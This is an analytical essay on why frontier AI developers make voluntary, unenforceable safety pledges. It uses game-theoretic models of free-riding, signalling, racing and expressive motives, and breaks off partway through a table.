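# Why AI developers make voluntary safety pledges on their own when no binding international agreement exists

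## What a unilateral safety pledge is and why it is puzzling

A unilateral safety pledge is a public promise that an AI developer makes about its own conduct and that no law or treaty enforces. The developer may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, to let outsiders inspect its work, or to hold a model back until the safeguards are good enough. Most such promises come from frontier developers, companies whose models are at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies have made such pledges since 2018, at first individually and since 2023 often in groups, with a government hosting.

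Keeping such a pledge takes money and time. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledging in September 2026 that monitoring and similar measures have significant costs. But if one company's caution prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including rivals that promised and spent nothing. A company that considered only its own finances would seem to have little reason to go first.

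### Pledges, contracts, laws and treaties

In a contract, two parties exchange promises and either can sue the other for breach. A national law binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it, and a regulator or a court punishes violations. A treaty binds states, which then have to make and enforce rules for the companies at home. A unilateral pledge has none of this machinery behind it. The company writes the promise, judges for itself whether it has kept it, and can usually rewrite it. (Pledges do not sit wholly outside the law. A company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices may fall foul of consumer or securities rules, but those rules punish the deception and not the missing safeguard.)

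A conditional pledge takes effect only if named others do the same. Tastan Sevinc (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI development* that in June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This requires nothing of Anthropic until the others act, and stating an expectation is weaker than committing to a pause.

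In the two best-known sets of AI pledges, companies accepted the same commitments, but each promised only its own conduct. Seven developers accepted eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) included red-teaming new models (deliberately attacking them to find failures) and publishing reports on what the models can and cannot do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same matters came into force. No company's duty depended on what another company did. If Meta had stopped testing, Google's promise would still have applied, and Google would have had no way to hold Meta to its promise.

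Nobody else could hold Meta to it either. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance and that the White House had not set up a mechanism to monitor these commitments.

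The Seoul signatories left themselves even more discretion. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while setting very different thresholds. Companies may also change their approaches, as long as they explain the changes publicly.

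These pledges are unilateral in form but may not be in motive. A company may have signed in 2023 only because its main rivals were signing too, which would make its decision conditional even though the text contained no condition. And since a government brokered both sets of pledges, "voluntary" here means that no law compelled the companies, though they may still have faced considerable political pressure.

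### The main pledges, 2018 to December 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI undertakes in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accept the White House commitments; eight more companies follow in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.
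- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to required safeguards.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies accept the Seoul commitments and promise to publish frameworks of their own; four more companies join later.
- June 2026: Anthropic makes its conditional pledge to slow or pause if others verifiably do.
- September 2026: Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI says it will follow.
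- 29 September 2026: Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has put off the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks.
- 3 December 2026: The six Accord companies agree on dates for carrying it out, the last of them 31 January 2027.
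- Early December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred" approach that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

Some of these entries are not obviously voluntary pledges. Donald Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it cannot be enforced in law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella attended the same meeting and did not sign, with no known penalty. The December deadlines are harder to classify. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cited a report that they are binding but added that nobody knows what, if anything, happens to a company that misses one. The White House's own wording, which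 appears in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), is that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, which is the language of a pledge. LaCasse also found the legal standing of the Dumfries House Principles unclear.

Anthropic's training delay is both an action and a pledge, because the company also said what it would do next. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety progress by January does not satisfy the company. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to embedded evaluators.

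### What the law already requires

A safety pledge is puzzling only if the law does not already require what it promises. Anthropic's 2023 safety framework was entirely voluntary. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of these policies. By then California had also passed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. These developers must now have a framework, though they still choose much of its content.

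In Europe, the AI Act places legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. METR's extracts show that signatories define measurable tiers of risk for their models under the Code.

The United States has gone less far at the national level. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Otherwise the federal government has left large developers to regulate themselves. Duball saw the September Accord as confirmation of that choice in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In an essay of November 2026, Amodei was still only proposing an outline for frontier AI legislation.

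No binding international agreement limits what developers may train or release. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it places duties on the states that join concerning human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the development of frontier models. In his September essay, Amodei listed steps governments might agree on, from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, to shared testing before release, to a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. These were all proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Amodei expected each to be harder to achieve than the one before. By November, according to Amodei, the United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

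### The free-rider problem

In economics, a public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. Free-riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it.

Suppose there are five developers. Each can spend 10 on a safeguard, and each safeguard is worth 3 to every one of the five, the one that paid included. (The unit doesn't matter.) A developer that pays alone spends 10 and gets back 3, so it loses 7, while each of its four rivals gains 3 for nothing. If all five pay, each receives five times 3, which is 15, and after its own spending of 10 comes out 5 ahead. If nobody pays, everyone stays at 0. The full set of outcomes for any one developer looks like this:

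| Rivals that pay | Result if this developer pays | Result if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |

In every row, paying leaves the developer 7 worse off than not paying. It spends 10 units to create 15 units of benefit, so the group gains, but the developer itself gets back only 3 of the 15. All five developers can reason this way, so they all refuse and end up with 0, when each would have had 5 if they had all paid. A developer does best when it refuses and the other four pay. More generally, the problem arises whenever a safeguard costs more than it returns to the developer that pays for it but less than it returns to all developers together. With *n* developers, a cost *c* and a benefit *b* to each, the condition is *b* < *c* < *nb*, which here is 3 < 10 < 15.

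The table also shows why a conditional pledge is appealing. If each developer promises to contribute only if the other four do, one refusal ends the scheme, so each developer chooses between 5 and 0 instead of between 5 and 12. This works only if the companies can check on one another, since a developer that secretly withholds its share still gets 12. In June 2026, Anthropic insisted on verification, which makes sense given this risk.

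Among real safeguards, slowing down is the clearest case of a burden that falls on one company. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The benefit of a lone slowdown is less certain than the example assumes. Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports the company's view that a pause by a single developer would mainly change who leads, and that a badly coordinated slowdown could even reduce safety if less careful developers kept going. If that is right, the 3 in the example is too high, and going first looks even worse, because the first company to stop might benefit almost no one until several others had stopped too.

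Sharing findings fits the example better. The White House signatories agreed to work towards exchanging information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards. When one company publishes a trick attackers used against its model, a rival can block the same trick without doing the research itself. The public gains from both fixes, but the company that did the research has helped a competitor.

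Guarding a model's weights is different because it mainly benefits the company that pays for it. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The White House signatories promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and to protect them like their most valuable trade secrets. If the safeguard in the example still costs 10 but is worth 12 to its owner and 1 to each rival, the owner will buy it without making a pledge. The protection also benefits others, because a thief could use a stolen model to attack them. Testing falls between these two cases. The White House text recommends red-teaming both as essential to successful products and as a guard against threats to national security, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons to want successful products.

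A single list of commitments can therefore mix real sacrifices with things the signatories would have done anyway, so the number of commitments is a poor measure of how much anyone gave up. The terms are also often mild. For example, the July 2023 commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

In the example, a company that pledges alone needs something worth more than 7 to make up its loss. Rivals might supply it by following. Each rival that pledges because the first company did adds 3, so three followers are enough but two are not. The gain might instead come from recruits, customers, investors or lawmakers who reward the company for pledging. Or the company's leaders may accept the loss because they value what the pledge expresses about them. A smaller pledge needs less of any of these. If the pledge is a tenth of the size,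 the loss is only 0.7, which a little goodwill can cover. Two questions therefore need evidence: why developers pledge at all, and why they pledge so modestly.

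## When acting alone pays: strategic models

### A decision rule

The possible ways of making up a lone pledger's loss in the five-developer example fit into one inequality. With a safeguard still costing 10 and worth 3 to every developer, a company gains by pledging if

3(1 + *k*) + *s* + *e* ≥ 10

Here *k* is the number of rivals that match, meaning they adopt the safeguard because this developer did. *s* is the competitive gain from the pledge in hiring, sales, finance or regulation, and *e* is the value the company's leaders place on what the pledge expresses about them. If *s* and *e* are both zero, three of the four rivals must match, as before. If they add up to 4, one matching rival is enough, and if they add up to 7, the developer needs none.

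A rival that would have adopted the safeguard anyway adds nothing to *k*, so the number of later signatories is an upper limit on the first company's influence and often a poor estimate of it. *k* can also be negative if a rival drops a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

A developer has to decide before it knows *k*. If each of its four rivals will match with probability *q*, it can expect 4*q* followers and breaks even when *q* is 7/12, or about 58%, which is a high level of confidence to need in every rival.

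The rule may also help explain why pledges are so modest. If a company shrinks its pledge to a tenth of the size and rivals match it with equally small ones, the company still needs three of them to follow. The hope that rivals will follow is therefore no reason to prefer a small pledge, unless they are more likely to match a small one. The other two terms may favor a small pledge, because a company can probably earn nearly as much goodwill from announcing a small one as a large one. If *s* and *e* add up to 1 in both cases, only the small pledge is worth making.

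Some safeguards, such as guarding an AI model's weights, can pass the test even when *k*, *s* and *e* are all zero. Whether the harder ones pass depends on whether rivals would match them, and in the basic example rivals have no reason to. For *k* to be positive, a strategic model therefore has to change something about the rival, such as what it knows, what it wants, what the safeguard costs it or what it expects to happen later.

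### Why a rival might match

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader who cannot give orders can get self-interested people to follow when the leader has a reason to mislead them. In his model, team members share what they produce, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. One member, the leader, knows how much the work is worth. Telling the others achieves nothing, because the leader wants them to work hard whatever the work is worth. But if the others see the leader work first, they can infer the work's value from how hard the leader works.

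An example with invented numbers shows why this is convincing. In a team of five, each unit of work by anyone is worth 1 to every member if the project is poor and 2 if it is good. Doing *x* units reduces a member's own payoff by *x*²/2. Self-interested members will therefore do 1 unit on a poor project and 2 on a good one. A leader who persuaded the other four that a poor project was good would get four extra units of work from them, so they have no reason to believe the leader.

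Now suppose the leader does 4 units. On a poor project, the leader would get only 4 even if the trick worked (12 units in total at 1 each, minus 8 for the leader's effort), compared with 4.5 from being honest (5 units, minus 0.5). The others can therefore infer that the project is good, and they do 2 units each. The leader gets 16, compared with 10 if the others had thought the project was poor. The followers get 22 each, more than the 18 that everyone would have had if the whole team had known the truth from the start, because the leader has to work harder to convince them.

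A frontier developer that tests its own models may know more than its rivals about how dangerous they are. A public warning costs it little, and rivals may suspect a commercial motive. They have better reason to take an expensive pledge seriously because it is a costly signal, one that a company without real concerns would find too expensive to imitate.

Leading by example can correct a rival's mistake about the danger, but it does little about a rival that understands the danger and prefers to free-ride. Hermalin's followers work harder because they learn that extra work is worthwhile for each of them individually. In the five-developer example, rivals who learned that a safeguard was worth 5 to each of them, not 3 as they had thought, still wouldn't pay 10 for it. They would match the leader only if they learned that the safeguard was worth at least 10 to each of them.

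The hidden fact might also be the cost of acting. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) considers countries that share a pollution problem and know that cutting emissions costs the same for all of them, but not how much. One country pays to find out but cannot prove what it found. If the cost is low, it makes a cut so large that it would not be worthwhile for a high-cost country. The others infer that their own costs are low and cut emissions too. Brandt mentions the 1987 negotiations on protecting the ozone layer, which seemed close to failure until producers developed cheap substitutes for the harmful chemicals. An AI developer might similarly show that a safeguard slows its products down less than its rivals had feared.

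Brandt's result holds only when costs are similar across countries. When they are unrelated, a country instead has an incentive to do less, to signal that its own costs are high so that others will do more.

Brandt also found that the country that goes first is the one with the highest estimate of how the others will respond, so it has probably overestimated their response. He calls this the curse of the initial mover. Suppose two rivals would actually match a pledge, and the five developers' guesses range from zero to four. Only a developer that guessed three or more would go first, and its guess would be too high. So if a company pledges and nobody follows, this is only weak evidence that the company never expected anyone to.

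Rivals might also match because they want to, whatever they have learned. Huck and Rey-Biel (2006) found in *Endogenous Leadership in Teams* that a leader benefits the whole team when its members dislike doing more or less than their colleagues. In the five-developer example, such a rival would match if lagging behind bothered it by more than 7.

Economists use the term conditional cooperation for a willingness to contribute as long as others do. Companies can cooperate this way out of self-interest alone if they deal with one another repeatedly, because a company that stopped contributing would lose the cooperation of the rest. Suppose all five developers pay for the safeguard every year until one fails to pay, after which they all stop for good. Each developer gets 5 a year while everyone pays, but one that cheats gets 12 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another year is always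 *d*, steady cooperation is worth an expected total of 5/(1 − *d*), which is at least 12 when *d* is 7/12 or more.

The models have different implications for exit clauses, which let a company drop its promise if a rival doesn't follow. In the repeated game, the threat to stop keeps rivals cooperating, so the company must be able to stop. But when the aim is to convince rivals of a hidden fact, an exit clause makes the promise less convincing, because the company can reverse it without losing much.

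Conditional cooperators may also need a definite commitment to match. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* combines game theory with a laboratory experiment and finds that commitments each country chooses for itself, as in the Paris Agreement, have only limited success. A single shared commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, may do better because each party can see that raising its own promise raises everyone else's. AI developers set their own risk thresholds, so their pledges are more like those made under the Paris Agreement.

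Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, is more optimistic about the Paris approach. He thinks scholars of climate politics have overrated free-riding, and that the main obstacle is often the lack of a reason to start. He gives three reasons. Climate policies tend to bring private benefits, such as cleaner local air, as well as public ones. Some countries, cities and companies value these benefits much more than others do, or can act much more cheaply. And early action makes later action cheaper or more attractive, so a few enthusiasts can bring in others, who in turn bring in more.

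In an example of such a chain among the five developers, the safeguard is still worth 3 to everyone. Some developers also get a private benefit from adopting it, and each adoption lowers the cost for the next developer by 2.

| Developer | Private benefit | Own return (3 + private benefit) | Cost when its turn comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 6 |
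| D | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 2 |

All five adopt, and none of them has to care about the others. But if A's private benefit were 6, nobody would start, even though nothing had changed for the other four. If C's benefit were 2, the chain would stop after B, with D and E still facing a cost of 6.

Whether this applies to AI depends on the safeguard. A written safety framework or a test for dangerous abilities is easier to produce once another company has published one. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks by December 2025, which looks like Hale's chain. However, many of them had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, so the reduced effort can't be the only reason. The model fits delays to training runs less well. The second company to delay learns little from the first that would shorten its own delay, although it does fall behind less while the first is also paused.

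Finally, a rival might do more because it expects an agreement later. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) models countries that will soon negotiate a treaty, each of which knows how badly pollution hurts it while the others do not. A badly affected country can prove that it is by cutting emissions early, by more than a less affected country would. The other countries then accept stricter targets. Brandt and Nannerup suggest that the European Union's proposal to cut emissions by 30% may have been such a signal.

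The result depends on the generous assumptions that a treaty always follows, that its targets depend on what the countries have come to believe about one another, and that everyone complies fully. Even then, a country that others believe to be badly affected has to accept a stricter target. Brandt and Nannerup concentrate on the case in which that country still gains overall, but their model does not guarantee this. AI developers have no such treaty in prospect, so the model applies to them only if they expect legislation or an international agreement that their early conduct could shape.

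### When rivals respond by doing less

In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) gave the classic argument that setting a good example can backfire. In his model, countries share a pollutant, and each cuts emissions until cutting one more unit costs it as much as it gains. Then one country decides to do more, for reasons Hoel doesn't explain, while the others keep pursuing their own interests.

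The five-developer example can't show what happens next, because each safeguard in it is worth 3 no matter how many already exist. Hoel assumes diminishing returns, so the more others do, the less a country gains from doing more itself. Suppose two developers make a total safety effort of *Q*. One more unit is worth 12 − *Q* to each of them and costs *q* to a developer that has already done *q* units. Each developer stops when its benefit from another unit equals its cost, which happens when both do 4 units and the total is 8.

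Now the first developer raises its effort to 6 and stays there. If the second stayed at 4, the total would be 10, and its last unit would cost 4 but be worth only 2 to it. So it cuts back to 3, where the total is 9 and the last unit's cost and value are both 3. The leader added 2 units, but the total rose by only 1. Summed over all units, a total effort of *Q* is worth 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 to each developer, and an individual effort of *q* costs *q*²/2, so the leader's payoff falls from 56 to 49.5 and its rival's rises from 56 to 63.

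When there are more rivals, their cuts offset more of the leader's added effort. If five such developers each start at 2 and one doubles its effort, the other four drop to 1.6 and the total rises only from 10 to 10.4. Rivals offset less if the cost of effort rises steeply, because they then have less reason to adjust. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) uses a five-country version of Hoel's model in a laboratory experiment. In its calculations, the leader goes from 30 units to 40, each of the others goes from 47 to 46, and the total rises from 218 to 224.

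A leader that cared only about its own payoff would instead use its head start to make less effort. In the two-developer example, if the second developer sees the first's choice before making its own, the first does best by cutting its effort from 4 to 2.4. The second then raises its effort to 4.8, and the total falls to 7.2.

Hoel's conclusion is weaker evidence against unilateral pledges than it may seem. Sturm and Weimann point out that he explicitly set aside the question of whether one country's action might lead others to do the same. His result is based on the assumption that it won't, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. His argument also depends on one party's effort replacing another's. This is plausible for shared research, since a company can skip work that a rival has already published. It is much less plausible for testing, because Google's tests of its own models don't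 make Meta's models safer and so give Meta no reason to test less.

Cuts in one country can also shift polluting production to countries that haven't made cuts. This is carbon leakage, which Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, treat as one part of a country's response to cuts elsewhere, alongside free-riding and an effect of changing incomes. The nearest equivalent in AI is when one developer withholds a model and a customer buys a less carefully tested one from a competitor instead. The public loses part of the benefit, and the cautious company loses a sale, which makes *s* negative. This problem is worst for a company that pledges first, while it is alone, and disappears if everyone matches the pledge.

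Unilateral action can also make a later agreement harder to reach. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, studied bargaining between countries that don't know each other's costs of cutting emissions. They found that if one country commits to large cuts beforehand, countries have less to gain from global cooperation, and an efficient agreement becomes less likely.

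In the five-developer example, before anyone acts, an agreement in which all five pay would raise each developer's payoff from 0 to 5. If one developer makes an unconditional pledge, the other four receive 3 for nothing, so the agreement is worth only 2 more to each of them. Suppose each of the four also has a hidden extra cost of complying, anywhere from 0 to 5. All of them would have been willing to sign before the pledge, but only about two in five would be afterwards. Hoel reached a similar conclusion by another route. According to Sturm and Weimann, he found that early cuts weaken the leading country's negotiating position, so the total reduction after negotiations is smaller than it would have been without them.

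Brandt and Nannerup seem to contradict this, but they assume the countries will reach an agreement and ask how strict it will be. Konrad and Thum ask whether the countries will reach an efficient agreement at all. If others might not sign, a conditional pledge is safer than an unconditional one because it gives rivals nothing until they join.

### Races for a single prize

In the models so far, coming first brings no gain or loss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only first place counts. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team's speed is its ability minus its level of safety, and the winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team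 wins safely, it gets 1 minus its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing to that team.

In one example, two teams know each other's abilities, one is ahead by 0.2, and the enmity between them is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.6. Overtaking is worth about 0.6 to the team behind, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it overtakes. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep lowering its safety level until it reaches 0.4, where the team behind would get 0.2 either way. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

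The leader's safety level in this example is its lead divided by the enmity. This helps explain why, in the general model, greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, as do additional teams, which tend to narrow the gap between the best two. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, a result its abstract describes as surprising. The verification that conditional pledges need does not have to reveal those capabilities, because an outside evaluator can confirm that a company's safeguards are in place without telling its rivals how far ahead it is.

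Suppose, with the same numbers, that the leading team makes an irrevocable pledge to keep its safety level at 0.8. The other team can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 40%. The team that pledged loses the race, and its payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3, while its rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This is the free-rider problem again, because the rival gets most of the benefit. But if the rival keeps its earlier safety level of 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Whether Anthropic is right to warn that a lone pause could reduce safety therefore depends on whether the company that takes the lead uses it to be more careful.

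Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, asked whether voluntary commitments could change the outcome of such a race. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. In their main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but it runs a risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. If that risk is 60%, each developer's average payoff per round is roughly as follows (leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way):

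| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which would be worth 150 per round, but it keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so it earns 60 on average. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the 50 they each earn when both are safe to the 30 they each earn when both are unsafe.

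At this speed, Han and colleagues find a conflict between individual and collective interests when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers come to act safely without outside pressure. Below it, taking risks serves both interests. This last result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, as a catastrophe caused by AI presumably would, safety would be worth enforcing over a wider range of risk.

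Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree to act safely before the race begins. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that then breaks it can be slowed down as punishment. A developer may also refuse openly, and then nobody punishes it for taking risks. The simulation has 100 players, who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

When punishment slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little, the results are good. At low risk, most players refuse to commit and race ahead. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the promise and punish anyone who breaks it. At higher risk, players act safely even without an agreement. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Punishment by players works partly because it slows a cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, while a safe developer that gives up 0.3 in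 speed to punish still moves at 0.7 and stays in front. If punishing slows the punisher by a full 1, the punisher stops, and Han and colleagues find that some players then commit and cheat.

Without punishment, the payoffs return to those in the table. A developer that signs and cheats gets 60, and the partner that kept its word gets 0. A developer that keeps the agreement is then no better protected than one that acts safely without an agreement. The White House signatories of 2023 were in roughly this position. Their commitments had neither penalties nor a condition that others take part, the two features that make agreements work in the model.

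The player most like a developer that pledges unilaterally is the one that stays safe without any agreement. It does well only when the risk is so high that reckless players ruin themselves, and a developer facing that much risk has a selfish reason to be careful anyway.

Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation could serve as a punishment. California's law on safety frameworks is closer to the outside institution they describe. But companies largely write their own promises, so a duty to keep them also gives companies a reason to promise less.

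## Expressive motives: models of pledging for its own sake

If no rival matches a pledge and nobody rewards it, only *e*, the value of what the pledge expresses about the company's leaders, can offset the loss of 7. An expressive motive is a reason to act based on what the act expresses about the actor, regardless of its consequences. Most of the theory comes from the study of voting, where people give up far less to express themselves.

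### Why voters express themselves

A single vote almost never changes who wins. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) puts the chance of deciding a US presidential election at 1 in 12,500 at most, and probably lower. Someone who cared only about affecting the result would usually stay at home. In *The nature of expressive returns*, a chapter of *Democracy and Decision*, Brennan and Lomasky (1993) therefore separate the benefit of an outcome from the benefit of revealing a preference. Sports fans get something out of cheering even when their team loses.

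This affects how people vote as well as whether they do. Suppose a new tax would help strangers and cost a voter $1,000. If the voter has a 1 in 12,500 chance of deciding the outcome, voting for the tax has an expected cost of 8 cents. A voter who would never donate $1,000 may still back the tax if feeling generous is worth more than 8 cents to them. Brennan and Lomasky conclude that fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2019) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*, they add that voting encourages extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious, because it is "virtually cost free".

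Hillman (2009), in *Expressive behavior in economics and politics*, describes expressive behaviour as seeking satisfaction from acts that confirm an identity, such as being generous, to oneself or to others. In his example, two taxpayers vote on whether to pay for a transfer to a third person, which goes ahead only if both agree. Voting yes brings 1 in satisfaction, and paying costs 2. Each taxpayer does best, with a gain of 1, by voting yes while the other votes no. If both vote yes, each ends up at −1. In a large election, everyone expects their own vote not to matter, so they all vote yes and each gets −1.

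A conditional safety pledge can work the same way. A company that offers to pause if its rivals do gets the credit immediately and has to pause only if they accept. If it would dislike a joint pause, it does best when a rival refuses. The offer is therefore weak evidence that the company wants the pause. In the five-developer example, by contrast, joint action leaves every developer 5 better off, so a company making the offer would hope that the others accepted.

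### Warm glow

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, considered people who give partly because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a "warm glow", the enjoyment of giving itself. Suppose a donor who cares only about the total a charity receives gives it 100. If the government taxes this donor 40 and passes the money to the charity, the donor will give only 60, and the charity will be no better off. A donor who also enjoys giving will cut the gift by less than 40, because paying the tax doesn't provide the same satisfaction. Andreoni found that government funding therefore only partly displaces such donors' gifts, which economists call incomplete crowding out.

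A developer that cares only about the overall level of safety might likewise relax when rivals do more, while one that values its own contribution would relax less. But this second motive, warm glow, may not be a strong one. *Why Do People Give* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) compared how people responded when others gave a little and when others gave a lot. Crowding out fell as others gave more, which fits a mixture of the two motives, because the need for a gift shrinks while the pleasure of giving remains. Still, the study found that warm glow was weak and that altruism explained most of the giving. Its subjects were individuals, and a company's leaders may differ from them.

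### What expression costs a company

Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, expect expressive motives to dominate when actors give up little to express themselves, as in voting. A developer decides its own pledge, so it faces the full loss of 7 rather than one 12,500th of it. The theory therefore predicts that developers will make pledges requiring little sacrifice, unless their conviction is strong. It still allows for pledges requiring a large sacrifice, because Hamlin and Jennings point out that even a sole decision-maker may reasonably value an expressive concern more than everything given up for it.

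The voting experiments that Hillman reviews give this prediction mixed support. Carter and Guerette let students vote between keeping $6 or $9 and having $2 go to charity, and told them how likely their vote was to be decisive. The students should have voted for charity more often when their votes mattered less, but the evidence for this was weak. Tyran compared a vote that bound everyone with one in which students who voted against donating could keep their money, and found no significant difference. But when Fischer offered students outcomes that let them keep $200, they responded to the odds as predicted. Hillman suspects that the smaller sums weren't worth the loss of feeling generous. If so, Fischer's experiment is the closest of the three to a developer's position when a lot of money is at stake.

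A pledge can require less sacrifice because of when it is made. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival required little sacrifice at the time, because no such rival was close to artificial general intelligence. The July 2023 commitments that covered only future models also postponed much of the sacrifice. Such promises resemble votes in that the person making them will probably not have to give anything up soon, but the resemblance ends if the promise's condition is met.

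### Whose values a company expresses

The people who choose a company's pledge usually bear only part of its cost. If a pledge costs the company 7, a founder with a 2% stake loses only 0.14, and so might make a pledge that the other shareholders would reject. An employee who signs a petition for stricter safeguards may risk even less.

A board can also pass a pledge that none of its members would have chosen alone. Suppose a pledge would leave each of nine directors 7 units worse off, but each gets 2 units of satisfaction from voting for it. A director deciding alone would reject it. But if the other eight are each equally likely to vote either way, a director's vote is decisive only about 27% of the time. The expected loss from voting yes is then about 1.9 units, less than the satisfaction gained. If all nine reason this way, the pledge passes unanimously and each director ends up 5 units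 worse off. Hamlin and Jennings argue more generally that a larger committee gives more weight to expression.

So *e* reflects the values of whoever controls the decision, and founders, staff and directors may disagree about what the company should express. A new chief executive or new directors can change *e* even if the danger from AI stays the same. An expressive pledge may therefore last only as long as the people who wanted it stay in charge.

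Outsiders can learn little about these values from the wording of a pledge. Hamlin and Jennings note that a politician who only wants to win can still give a speech that appeals to voters' desire to express themselves. Similarly, a chief executive can talk about duty because customers or recruits like to hear it. That gain belongs in *s*, the competitive gain, not in *e*.

### Why the best pledge may be a small one

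A small pledge may earn nearly as much goodwill as a large one, and a simple formula shows how small the best pledge then is. Suppose a company can choose any stringency *x*, from 0 for no pledge to 1 for the full safeguard. The pledge costs 10*x*, returns 3*x* in safety and earns 4√*x* in esteem or self-respect. The square root means that the first steps earn the most: a quarter of the safeguard earns half of the esteem. The company's net gain is

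4√*x* − 7*x*

The marginal cost of stringency is 7, and its marginal benefit is 2/√*x*. The two are equal when √*x* is 2/7, so the best *x* is 4/49, or about 0.08 of the full safeguard.

| Stringency | Esteem or self-respect | Cost minus safety returned | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
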